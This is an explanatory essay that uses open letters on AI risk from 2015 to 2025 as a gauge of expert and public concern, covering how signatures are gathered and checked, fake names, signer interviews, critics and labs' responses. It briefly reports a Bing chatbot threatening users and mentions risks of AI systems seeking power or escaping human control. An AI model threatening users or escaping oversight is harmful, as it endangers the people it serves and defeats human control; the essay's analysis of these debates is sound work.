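# Open letters on AI risk from 2023 to 2025 as a measure of concern

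## What a signed letter can show about concern

An open letter on AI risk is a short public text in which scientists, executives and other well-known people warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and usually ask companies or governments to act. Most signers sign text that someone else wrote. Organisers present the names as evidence that more and more experts are worried, and newspapers tend to open their reports with the number of signers and the most famous names.

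In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. On 22 October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The news agency AFP counted more than 700 signers that day, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

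The demand had grown from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date, and fewer people had signed it at the start. Once the public could sign, the later letter drew more signatures. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) reached 31,810, while the institute puts the 2025 statement at 134,015. Judged by the initial counts, concern about AI shrank by a third in two and a half years, but judged by the later totals, it quadrupled. How much the difference between the two letters shows about how worried people are depends a good deal on how organisers produce these lists.

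### How organisers make a letter

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused non-profit groups and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The other signatories learned of the text only when the institute asked them to sign it.

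The Center for AI Safety prepared a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the centre first showed it to a few high-profile researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It spread from them to several of the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed it.

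Organisers often give journalists the text and the names in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a fixed hour, so that the stories all appear together. In 2023 somebody broke the embargo on the pause letter by posting it on social media, and pranksters or opponents added false names to the list. The 2025 embargo seems to have held. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped 4:01 AM UTC, one minute past midnight on the east coast of the United States, which looks very much like the end of an embargo.

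The launch list is the set of names that organisers publish when a letter comes out, and most of the people on it were invited to sign. Many organisers then let anybody sign through an online form, so the total depends on how long the form stays open and how hard people promote it. The Center for AI Safety also has a form, but its *Statement on AI Risk* lists nearly every name under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", with a post or title beside it. Its list is therefore more like an extended launch list than a petition.

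Both organisations check the signatures. The Future of Life Institute requires every signer to confirm an email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the rest. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes confirmation by email or personal contact. These checks establish that a real person meant to sign and should keep most impostors off the list, but they don't show how much the signer knows about AI or how he or she interpreted the text.

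### The two organisers

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, says it aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Some of its early money came from people who also signed its letters. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded the private conference that led to the institute's first letter on AI. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Elon Musk then gave US$10 million for research grants that the institute would administer.

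At that time volunteers ran the institute. It now has more than 35 full-time staff and a newsletter with over 70,000 readers, and since February 2026 it has run what it describes as a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The same institute organised the 2015 letter and the 2025 statement, but its capacity to collect signatures was far greater in 2025, which matters for any comparison over time.

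The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and drawing more people into work on the subject. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI researcher. Both organisations want worried people to speak up, and both decide whom to ask, when and in what words, so neither is a neutral pollster.

### Reset, decay and change of composition

If the letters do carry some information about concern, they might follow at least three patterns. In a reset, a new warning or advance in AI brings concern back to its earlier peak or above it. In decay, each new warning or advance draws a weaker response than the one before, as happens with alarms that people have heard too often. In a change of composition, the number of signatories does not fall, but the kinds of people who sign change.

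Four measures can help to tell these patterns apart: the length and eminence of the launch list, the signatories' professional backgrounds, the strength of the demand, and media uptake, meaning the amount, prominence and duration of news coverage. The weakest demand is for attention to a risk, and the strongest is for a legal prohibition. The table shows what one would expect to find in each case. A repeat signatory is someone who signed more than one of the letters.

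| Measure | If concern resets | If concern decays | If the composition changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch list | As long as before or longer, with many repeat signatories | Shorter, with fewer eminent names | About as long, with mostly new names |
| Backgrounds | AI researchers and company leaders sign in similar numbers | Committed campaigners remain and few newcomers join | Other groups, such as politicians, clergy or entertainers, replace researchers and executives |
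| Strength of the demand | Holds or rises without driving signers away | Organisers soften the text to keep names, or keep the text and lose them | Moves towards whatever the new signers care about |
| Media uptake | As wide and as lasting as before | Fewer and shorter stories, gone sooner | Holds up, with stories that dwell on who signed |

The strength of the demand has to be considered separately because it partly determines the other measures. People sign when their concern outweighs the trouble that the commitment may bring, and endorsing a ban brings more trouble than endorsing a research programme. A list that stays the same length while the demand gets stronger is therefore good evidence of a reset, and a list that shrinks while the demand stays the same or softens is good evidence of decay. But a list that shrinks while the demand gets stronger could mean either that people are less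 worried or that they are just as worried and think a ban goes too far. This is what happened between the launches in March 2023 and October 2025, so the drop from 1,100 to 700 signatures proves little by itself.

A broader group of signers is also ambiguous evidence of concern. The Center for AI Safety called the 2025 signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. If bishops and broadcasters signed alongside the researchers from earlier letters, the letter would show renewed concern with added support, but if they replaced those researchers, its breadth would hide a loss. Telling these apart requires comparing the names on the letters and counting who dropped out as well as who joined.

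Media coverage is also a weak measure of concern because editors like famous people. *Fortune* put Musk and Wozniak in its headline in 2023. Two and a half years later it ran an Associated Press story, O'Brien (2025), titled *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. An organiser who recruits celebrities can expect headlines whether or not anybody has become more worried about AI.

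### Why a signature is weak evidence of belief

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought the risk was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, serious but no reason to panic, and he had read the statement as making that comparison. The headlines about extinction surprised him. Schneier was one of several hundred signers, and his case doesn't show that the others shared his reading. Still, a count of signatures gives his name the same weight as that of someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

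The signers of the 2025 statement had quite different concerns. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their remarks. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and earns money from advertising. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, feared for the foundations of common humanity. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, and he wanted the public to have more of a say.

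Russell, who signed the same call for a prohibition, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. This complicates ranking letters by the strength of their demands. The 2025 text would rank near the top based on its wording, but considerably lower based on the description by Russell, one of its most expert signers.

Organisers write with these differences in mind. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement to 22 words, Hendrycks told Roose, so that experts who disagreed about the exact risks or the remedies could still sign together. He thought a menu of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. The pause letter, published two months earlier, was much closer to such a menu. Besides the six-month halt, it contained proposals for new regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic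 media, auditing, legal liability, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Each item gives a potential signer another reason to refuse, or to sign with private reservations. The institute conceded in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed with it completely.

A short text tends to attract more names than a long one when the level of concern is the same, but a short text isn't necessarily mild. The 2025 call for a prohibition is only 30 words long, yet it is far more demanding than the seven or so policies in the pause letter.

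A missing signature is also poor evidence that someone is unconcerned. The pause letter drew few signatures from the leading AI laboratories, yet by the end of May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction risk. They probably did not all become concerned during those nine weeks. They may have disliked a pause, which would have applied to their own companies. Hendrycks offered another explanation, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

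Both organisers also state that they hope to change what people are willing to say. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* each give the creation of "common knowledge" as a purpose, meaning that experts share a worry, know that their colleagues share it, and know that the colleagues know. To the extent that this works, an early letter makes it easier for people to sign later. Lists of signatories could then grow for some years even if private concern stayed the same, because more people would feel free to express it.

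Running signature counts pose the largest problem because they follow promotion so closely. The 2025 statement had over 15,000 signatures by the evening of its release. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter from the following weeks, put the figure at almost 65,000, asked readers to sign and share, and recommended a video that urged viewers to do the same. A later copy of the statement's page has 71,390 signatures, and the institute discloses beside the total that 5,000 of them came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Such a count measures a campaign's reach at least as much as its signers' concern.

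A letter's signature count can rise even as people become less willing to sign it. Suppose an organiser sends a letter to 500 AI researchers and 200 sign. The organiser then opens it to the public, and 5 per cent of the 100,000 people who see the page sign, bringing the total to 5,200. Two years later the organiser sends the same text to the same researchers, and only 120 sign. But the organiser now has a long mailing list and a friend with a popular video channel, so a million people see the page. Of these, 4 per cent sign, bringing the new total to 40,120. The total has risen almost eightfold, while the share of researchers who sign has fallen from 40 to 24 per cent and the share of public viewers who sign has fallen from 5 to 4 per cent.

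The launch list works better in this example, since it drops from 200 names to 120 as it should, but only because the organiser asked the same people. Had the second round of letters gone to 1,000 researchers, the same 24 per cent would have produced 240 names, and the launch list would have grown. One also needs the number of refusals, which organisers seldom disclose. Neither the centre's press release of 2023 nor Hardin's account of the 2025 launch includes the number of people approached. Following the same individuals from one letter to the next avoids part of this problem, though a person's absence from a list may still mean only that nobody asked them.

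### The letter of 2015

The institute's first letter on AI supplies an earlier baseline. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) followed a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and asked only for more research on making AI systems reliable, useful and able to do what people want. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which helped to organise the conference, counted just over 70 signers on 11 January. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed thirteen outlets as a sample of the press coverage, including the BBC and CNBC. *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, in the trade publication CIO, soon reported more than 1,000 signers. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue, the editor's note gave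 nearly 7,000, and the counter on the institute's page eventually reached 11,251, about 160 times the launch figure, although the text had not changed. The early names are more informative than the total. They include Hinton, Bengio, Musk, Stephen Hawking, the founders of DeepMind, Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but his name was missing from the extinction statement when it came out in 2023. The 2015 letter did not ask anyone to stop building anything, which probably explains why LeCun and Huang signed the same letter as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

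## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute asked for more research in its 2015 open letter, and in 2023 it asked companies to pause training their next models. The institute dates the second letter 22 March, but the public first saw it on the night of 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

### The text

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute started from a standard that the field had supposedly already accepted. Under the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care that matches its importance. The institute claimed that nobody was doing so, and that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

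The letter then asked whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation. The institute held that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide these matters. It also held that labs should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be firmer for systems with greater possible effects.

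The letter then supports its call for a pause by citing OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. The letter's reply is "We agree. That point is now."

The letter called for the six-month halt in training to begin immediately, to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

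The letter's most demanding requirement is that shared safety protocols make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Its footnote cites the OECD AI Principles as legal precedent, but they require only that AI systems function appropriately and not pose unreasonable safety risk, which is a much lower bar. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and did not set out what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the letter's wider reforms, such as new regulators, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A signer could therefore reasonably have understood the demand as a short break or as something closer to an open-ended halt.

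The proposed pause was narrow in scope. Labs could keep improving and selling their existing systems, and the Future of Life Institute said very few companies could train anything beyond GPT-4. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. As precedents, the letter lists human cloning, human germline modification, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. The FAQs add the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and officials prohibited some recombinant DNA experiments and wrote rules for the rest.

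The weakest part of the demand was that the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had left the details of GPT-4 out of its technical report, as Akhil (2023) pointed out that same week in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, so outsiders could hardly have known where such a threshold lay. Kahn noted in his report on the launch that the letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). He had an obvious interest in criticizing the letter, but the complaint was fair. The institute published a separate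 paper of policy recommendations on 12 April, after people had already signed the letter.

### From 1,125 names to 31,810

Silicon Republic's *1,100 signatories call for a pause in training 'giant AI systems'* (2023) and The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* both counted 1,125 signatories on 29 March. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported more than 1,400 before the end of the month. By 1 April the list had about 1,800 names, according to a summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting in Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

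Signatures were coming in far faster than these numbers grew. Akhil's newsletter, dated 31 March, already claimed over 30,000 signers, as did Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, which seems to date from the same week. In a notice above the names, the institute said it was still collecting signatures but, because of high demand, had stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up. Gorrell copied out the notice in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. For some days, the letter had a published list of under 2,000 names and an unpublished pool more than fifteen times as long.

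The institute drew on the pool when it advertised the letter. In its FAQs of 31 March, it counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signers, and these two groups alone outnumbered the published list. The chief executive figure probably sounds more impressive than it is, because anybody who runs a company with two employees can enter "CEO" on a form.

After that the count barely moved. The institute was still using "more than 30,000" a year later, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* listed 31,810 in May 2026, as did the letter's own page in August 2026. If the early figure was accurate, at least nine in ten of the people now on the list signed within a few days of the launch. So the total measures one week's excitement, and its failure to grow later is weak evidence that worry was fading, because the moment for signing a request to pause "immediately"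 had passed.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a total of over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, which doesn't fit the other figures. It cites no source, and the institute never seems to have claimed so many. The most natural guess is that 50,000 was the number of forms submitted before the institute removed duplicates, spam and unconfirmed addresses. If so, the checks removed more than a third of the entries. But the number could equally be a mistake, so it's safest to leave it out of any comparison with other letters.

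### Names that did not belong there

Before the embargo ended, the names of Altman and Bill Gates were near the top of the list. Altman's in particular surprised people because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop. Gorrell wrote to the institute, and Anthony Aguirre, its vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Several people working in AI told Gorrell privately that they did not trust any of the names.

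Some false signatures were easy to spot. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *FLI open letter* reproduced an entry for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China" that included his medals. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that the film assassin John Wick was still listed on 29 March, as a massage therapist. The false signature of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did more harm because it was believable, and LeCun had to announce on Twitter that he opposed the letter.

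The institute tightened its checks within about three days. A commenter on Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, had already noticed the email confirmation on the morning of 29 March. In its FAQs of 31 March, the institute gave an assurance that all the signatories "on top of the list" were genuine, but it did not extend this to the thousands further down.

The false names matter less for measuring concern than the embarrassment at the time would suggest. Nearly all the attention had gone to the famous names, which were also the easiest to check. A Reuters reporter confirmed to Gorrell that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generator company Stability AI, had really signed. Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature on its website in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. But the fakes made the launch list unreliable for some days,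 and the figure of 1,125 that many newspapers printed included at least a few joke signatures.

### The launch list

Struckman and Kupiec write that the institute had signatures from hundreds of top researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. Academics were the core of the group. They included Bengio, Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, who is the institute's president, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and well-known critic of language models. Company founders also signed, including Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Evan Sharp of Pinterest, and Mostaque. Signatories from outside technology included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the American politician Andrew Yang.

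A few signers worked for the companies that the letter was aimed at. The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one Google developer. Silicon Republic mentioned researchers at Meta, and Vice added Microsoft. Nobody from OpenAI had signed by the time these reports appeared. These employees signed for themselves, and no head of a leading laboratory joined them. Mostaque came nearest to being an exception, but his company, Stability AI, trained large models without competing to build a successor to GPT-4.

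The letter's initial signatories included many professors and many founders who had made their fortunes outside AI, but few people who could have carried out the pause.

Some who did sign had reservations. Marcus told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Mostaque tweeted, within a day or so of the launch, that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea and didn't agree with everything in the letter. He signed despite disagreeing with its central request, and it would help to know how many others did the same.

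### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the letter's signatories for a course in the spring of 2023. Their study was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and then almost every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected a colleague's email to get through. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered two online questionnaires to anyone who was too busy. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Those 21 lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved the passages about themselves.

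Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, director of research at an AI institute of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person who asked for anonymity had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that people sign such a letter if, on average, they share its sentiment.

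The signatories wanted to be heard, some by developers, others by regulators, and many by the public. Peter Reiner, a professor in the psychiatry department of the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a market where any firm that slowed down alone would lose. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Among those hoping to reach the public, Baeza-Yates signed a text he disagreed with because the famous names on it were likely to have an effect. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders declared AI too important to leave to the free market.

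The interviewees' worries were also much more varied than those in the letter. Most mentioned the loss of jobs. They also mentioned disinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, criminals cloning voices to fake a kidnapping, and a few companies gathering more power than most states. Several objected to engineers releasing products that they did not understand, and Winfield compared this with a railway company adopting "move fast and break things". He was also angry that Kenyan workers moderate content for Meta on low pay and without psychological support. Only a few people brought up the environment. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it would be reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4.

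All 37 respondents had signed the letter, as the students acknowledge, so the study contains nothing about experts who refused. The sample also leans towards academics with a public email address. About three quarters of the people the students emailed did not reply, perhaps because those who were convinced felt no need to explain themselves. But even if all 106 of them had signed because they fully expected a pause, close to a quarter of those emailed would have signed without expecting one. The true share is probably a good deal higher, though the sample can't show how much, and the result can't be generalised to the 30,000 people who signed online.

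This makes the letter a poor indicator of belief in extinction or of support for a pause. It is a better indicator of the broader conviction that companies were moving too fast, which everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from shared. None of them thought the free market alone should govern AI. Signers who disliked the text were not necessarily less worried than those who liked it. Vardi was among the respondents who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, a stronger measure than a six-month pause. He thought that doomsday was not upon us, but that there was a "clear and present danger" to deal with now.

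### The charge that the letter ignored present harms

Several of the sharpest critics already thought large language models were dangerous. The letter's first sentence refers to "extensive research" on the risks of AI, and the attached note lists twelve works. They include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, alongside books and papers on superintelligence and on AI systems that seek power.

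Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the institute had misused her work by citing it for a claim she rejected. She and her colleagues had warned against the rush to build ever larger language models. But she wrote that the risks they described were the concentration of power in a few people's hands, the reproduction of existing oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the information people rely on, and never that AI was too powerful. Hendrix reports that she agreed with parts of the letter's policy proposals and was glad about the question on propaganda. She called the questions after it "unhinged AI hype" that helped the companies sell their products.

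Gebru, who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, found it ironic that the signers wanted to halt anything stronger than GPT-4 but passed over GPT-4's own problems. Her examples were the industry's very low pay for African workers doing traumatic work and the mass taking of data. The letter's terms would have let OpenAI keep selling GPT-4 throughout the pause. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI, told Hendrix that he liked the idea of a pause. But he wanted it to cover systems already in use and to come with a plan for what would follow.

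Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, published an essay with Sayash Kapoor on 29 March entitled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. On Twitter he granted that loss of control of civilisation is a valid long-term concern, but complained that people had repeatedly used such concerns to draw attention away from present harms, including information security failures. He also predicted that if the public came to believe these models were frighteningly capable, the companies the letter was meant to restrain would benefit. They would have a reason to restrict access to the models, fewer outsiders could examine them, and the real defects would become harder to fix.

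In its FAQs, the institute answered "absolutely not" to the charge that it neglected present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, environmental damage and the concentration of economic power among the harms it found deeply concerning, pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, and argued that people need not choose between caring about present and future harms. In response to the charge of hype, it said that many leading scientists believe AI that matches people at almost any task is achievable, and that several laboratories are openly trying to build it. It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon this would happen, but thought the consequences of being right were too large to ignore.

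These answers deal well enough with the accusation of indifference. The letter's first two questions are about propaganda and jobs, and several of its proposals, such as watermarks and liability for harm, would apply to existing systems. The institute has a weaker answer on the choice of remedy, because Gebru was right that a pause in training does nothing for a worker or a user whom GPT-4 is already harming. The FAQs also don't answer Bender's point about the citation. Narayanan predicted that companies would close off their models, but they had commercial reasons to do so with or without the letter.

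The apparent division between those who feared the future and those who cared about the present looks much less clear in Struckman and Kupiec's interviews. Winfield, who signed, was angry about the same kind of badly paid work as Gebru, and Vardi, who also signed, worried about phishing and polarisation. A fair number of the signatories might have preferred a letter written by Bender and Gebru. The letter's wording kept out some of the people who were most alarmed about language models, which is a serious problem for anyone counting signatures to measure concern.

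People who feared catastrophe also had doubts, mostly tactical. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post was wary of risking reputation on a proposal that seemed insufficiently thought through, at a time when political interest was likely to grow. Chris Leong reported a fear that the letter would look like "crying wolf". He supported it anyway because, he argued, people seldom do the same thing twice and it is even harder to make them pay attention twice. In that comment, posted on the first day, he in effect predicted that later letters would draw a weaker response.

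### What the laboratories did

No laboratory announced a pause. In September 2023, when the six months would have been ending, Tegmark, the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He blamed competition, which he thought was too intense for any one executive to hold back, and called the result a "race to the bottom". Most of the signers the students reached in the spring had not expected a pause either.

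Reiner had thought in April that companies might be moving more slowly than they otherwise would have, but admitted that nobody could know. In *The Pause Letter*, published on the first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, and had put vast sums into the infrastructure for training larger models. He no longer looked to voluntary restraint, and wrote that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" by lawmakers.

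Governments did not impose a moratorium either, though the letter had asked them to if the labs did not pause, but they did discuss it. Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, lists a group of twelve European lawmakers who asked for an international summit and for special rules for the large models on which other products are built. Members of a United States Senate subcommittee talked about the letter at a hearing on AI in defence, and the heads of three international standards bodies cited it. A year later, Aguirre pointed to an American executive order, a summit in Britain at which 28 countries signed a declaration, and the EU's AI Act as signs of the letter's influence, though this was the organiser's assessment of its own work. The EU had been working on its act well before the letter, and on the day the letter came out Hendrix already described the act as likely to pass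 that year.

Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signers, went on to launch his own AI laboratory. According to a press report quoted in the thread under Stein-Perlman's post, he registered a company named X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, nearly three weeks before the letter came out. The report said he had secured thousands of processors for it and was recruiting engineers from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. By July he had launched it publicly as xAI, which he said aimed to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction (Fortune, 2023). Some commentators concluded that he had wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up. The suspicion was not unreasonable, since he had helped to found OpenAI and left it in 2018 after its leaders refused to let him take it over. But he had also signed the 2015 letter, when he had no such company. Founding xAI did not break the terms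 of the pause, which covered only the training of models stronger than GPT-4, although he probably wanted that many processors to train such models.

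## The May 2023 statement on extinction and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declare that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask any company to stop anything.

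A signer accepts that AI brings some risk of human extinction and that reducing it should be a global priority. The statement leaves open how large the risk is, when it might arise, how an AI system could kill everyone, and who should do what about it. Both a researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand and one who expects a catastrophe within ten years can sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes agreement easier still. Few people expect either to kill every human being, so a signer can take the statement to mean that AI might do harm on a similar scale, which is roughly how Bruce Schneier took it.

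The text was short enough that experts who disagreed about remedies could sign it together. Hendrycks also wanted to correct the belief, which he told Roose was held even by people in AI, that there were only "a handful of doomers". He said many of their colleagues voiced concern in private. Above the statement, the Center for AI Safety writes that people can find it difficult to speak about the most severe risks. If the aim was to make that easier, the list of names mattered more than the wording.

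### Who signed, and how the list grew

More than 350 people had signed at launch, over 100 of them professors of AI. Hinton and Bengio were listed first. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety named signatories who had written the standard textbooks: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig on AI in general, Bengio and Ian Goodfellow on deep learning, and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It also named Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, and David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

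Many signers came from outside computing, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Daniel Dennett, the climate scientist Alan Robock, a former chair of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a former UN disarmament chief and Kersti Kaljulaid, the former president of Estonia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, signers came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil. Signatures from people outside computing are good evidence that the worry had spread among scientists but weak evidence that it was correct, so the centre's press release went too far in claiming that this coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A professor of infectious disease can judge whether the comparison with pandemics is apt, but probably knows no more than other educated people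 about whether an AI system could escape human control.

Pranksters had put the names of Altman, Bill Gates and Yann LeCun on the pause letter. Altman and Gates did sign the May statement. LeCun did not, and the centre pointed out in its release that no leader from Meta had signed. Only two people on the later list gave Meta as their employer, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Andrew Ng, whose online courses taught machine learning to many engineers, did not sign either. The heads of the AI laboratories signed, but Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whose much larger companies owned or financed two of those laboratories, did not. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed.

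The 22-word statement was broad enough that people who thought doom was remote could sign it. Moshe Vardi did, having also signed the pause letter although he thought that doomsday was not upon us. Presumably he saw no contradiction between thinking doom remote and wanting governments to guard against it.

The list then grew slowly. In October 2024, seventeen months after the launch, the centre's page showed about 690 names, roughly twice the launch figure. The true number may have been somewhat higher, because the page had a button to show more. The pause letter, which anybody could sign, grew about 28-fold, almost entirely within days.

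By January 2026 the Center for AI Safety's page showed only fifty names and no total, so the present size of the list is unknown. The list had probably stopped growing much, since the first 49 names were the same, and in the same order, as fifteen months earlier, and the page still described Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, a post he had left in May 2024.

On the October 2024 list, around 65 signers gave a post at Google DeepMind, about 30 at OpenAI and about 15 at Anthropic, together close to one in six. Adding Microsoft and the rest of Google brings the share to about a fifth. The others were mostly academics, with some politicians, officials, founders, journalists and charity staff. The centre's headings are only a loose guide to expertise, since its "AI Scientists" include Meta's director of marketing science and its "Other Notable Figures" include a Harvard professor of computer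 science.

### What the chief executives' signatures prove

Newspapers led with the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, which showed that the people in charge of some of the world's most advanced AI systems were willing to put their names to a public warning about extinction. After 30 May 2023, none of the three could easily dismiss the risk as science fiction before a parliamentary committee. The signatures also showed that some people who understood the technology from the inside shared the fear.

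Apart from that, signing had few consequences for them. The statement contains no commitment that a company could break. Altman could have signed it and approved a larger training run the same day without contradicting it. The pause letter asked for a halt to such runs, and none of the three signed it. Nor did any of them sign the call for a prohibition in October 2025. When an executive endorses a warning but refuses measures that would restrain his own company, his signature doesn't show whether he is not very worried, or is very worried but believes that a halt would only give the lead to a less careful rival.

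In its newsletter the following week, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, complained that Nadella had celebrated an AI race while Microsoft's Bing chatbot was threatening users. It also criticised OpenAI, although Sam Altman and Jan Leike had both signed the statement. Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), had cautioned against a scramble to integrate language models everywhere. Days later, OpenAI released plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and buy things online.

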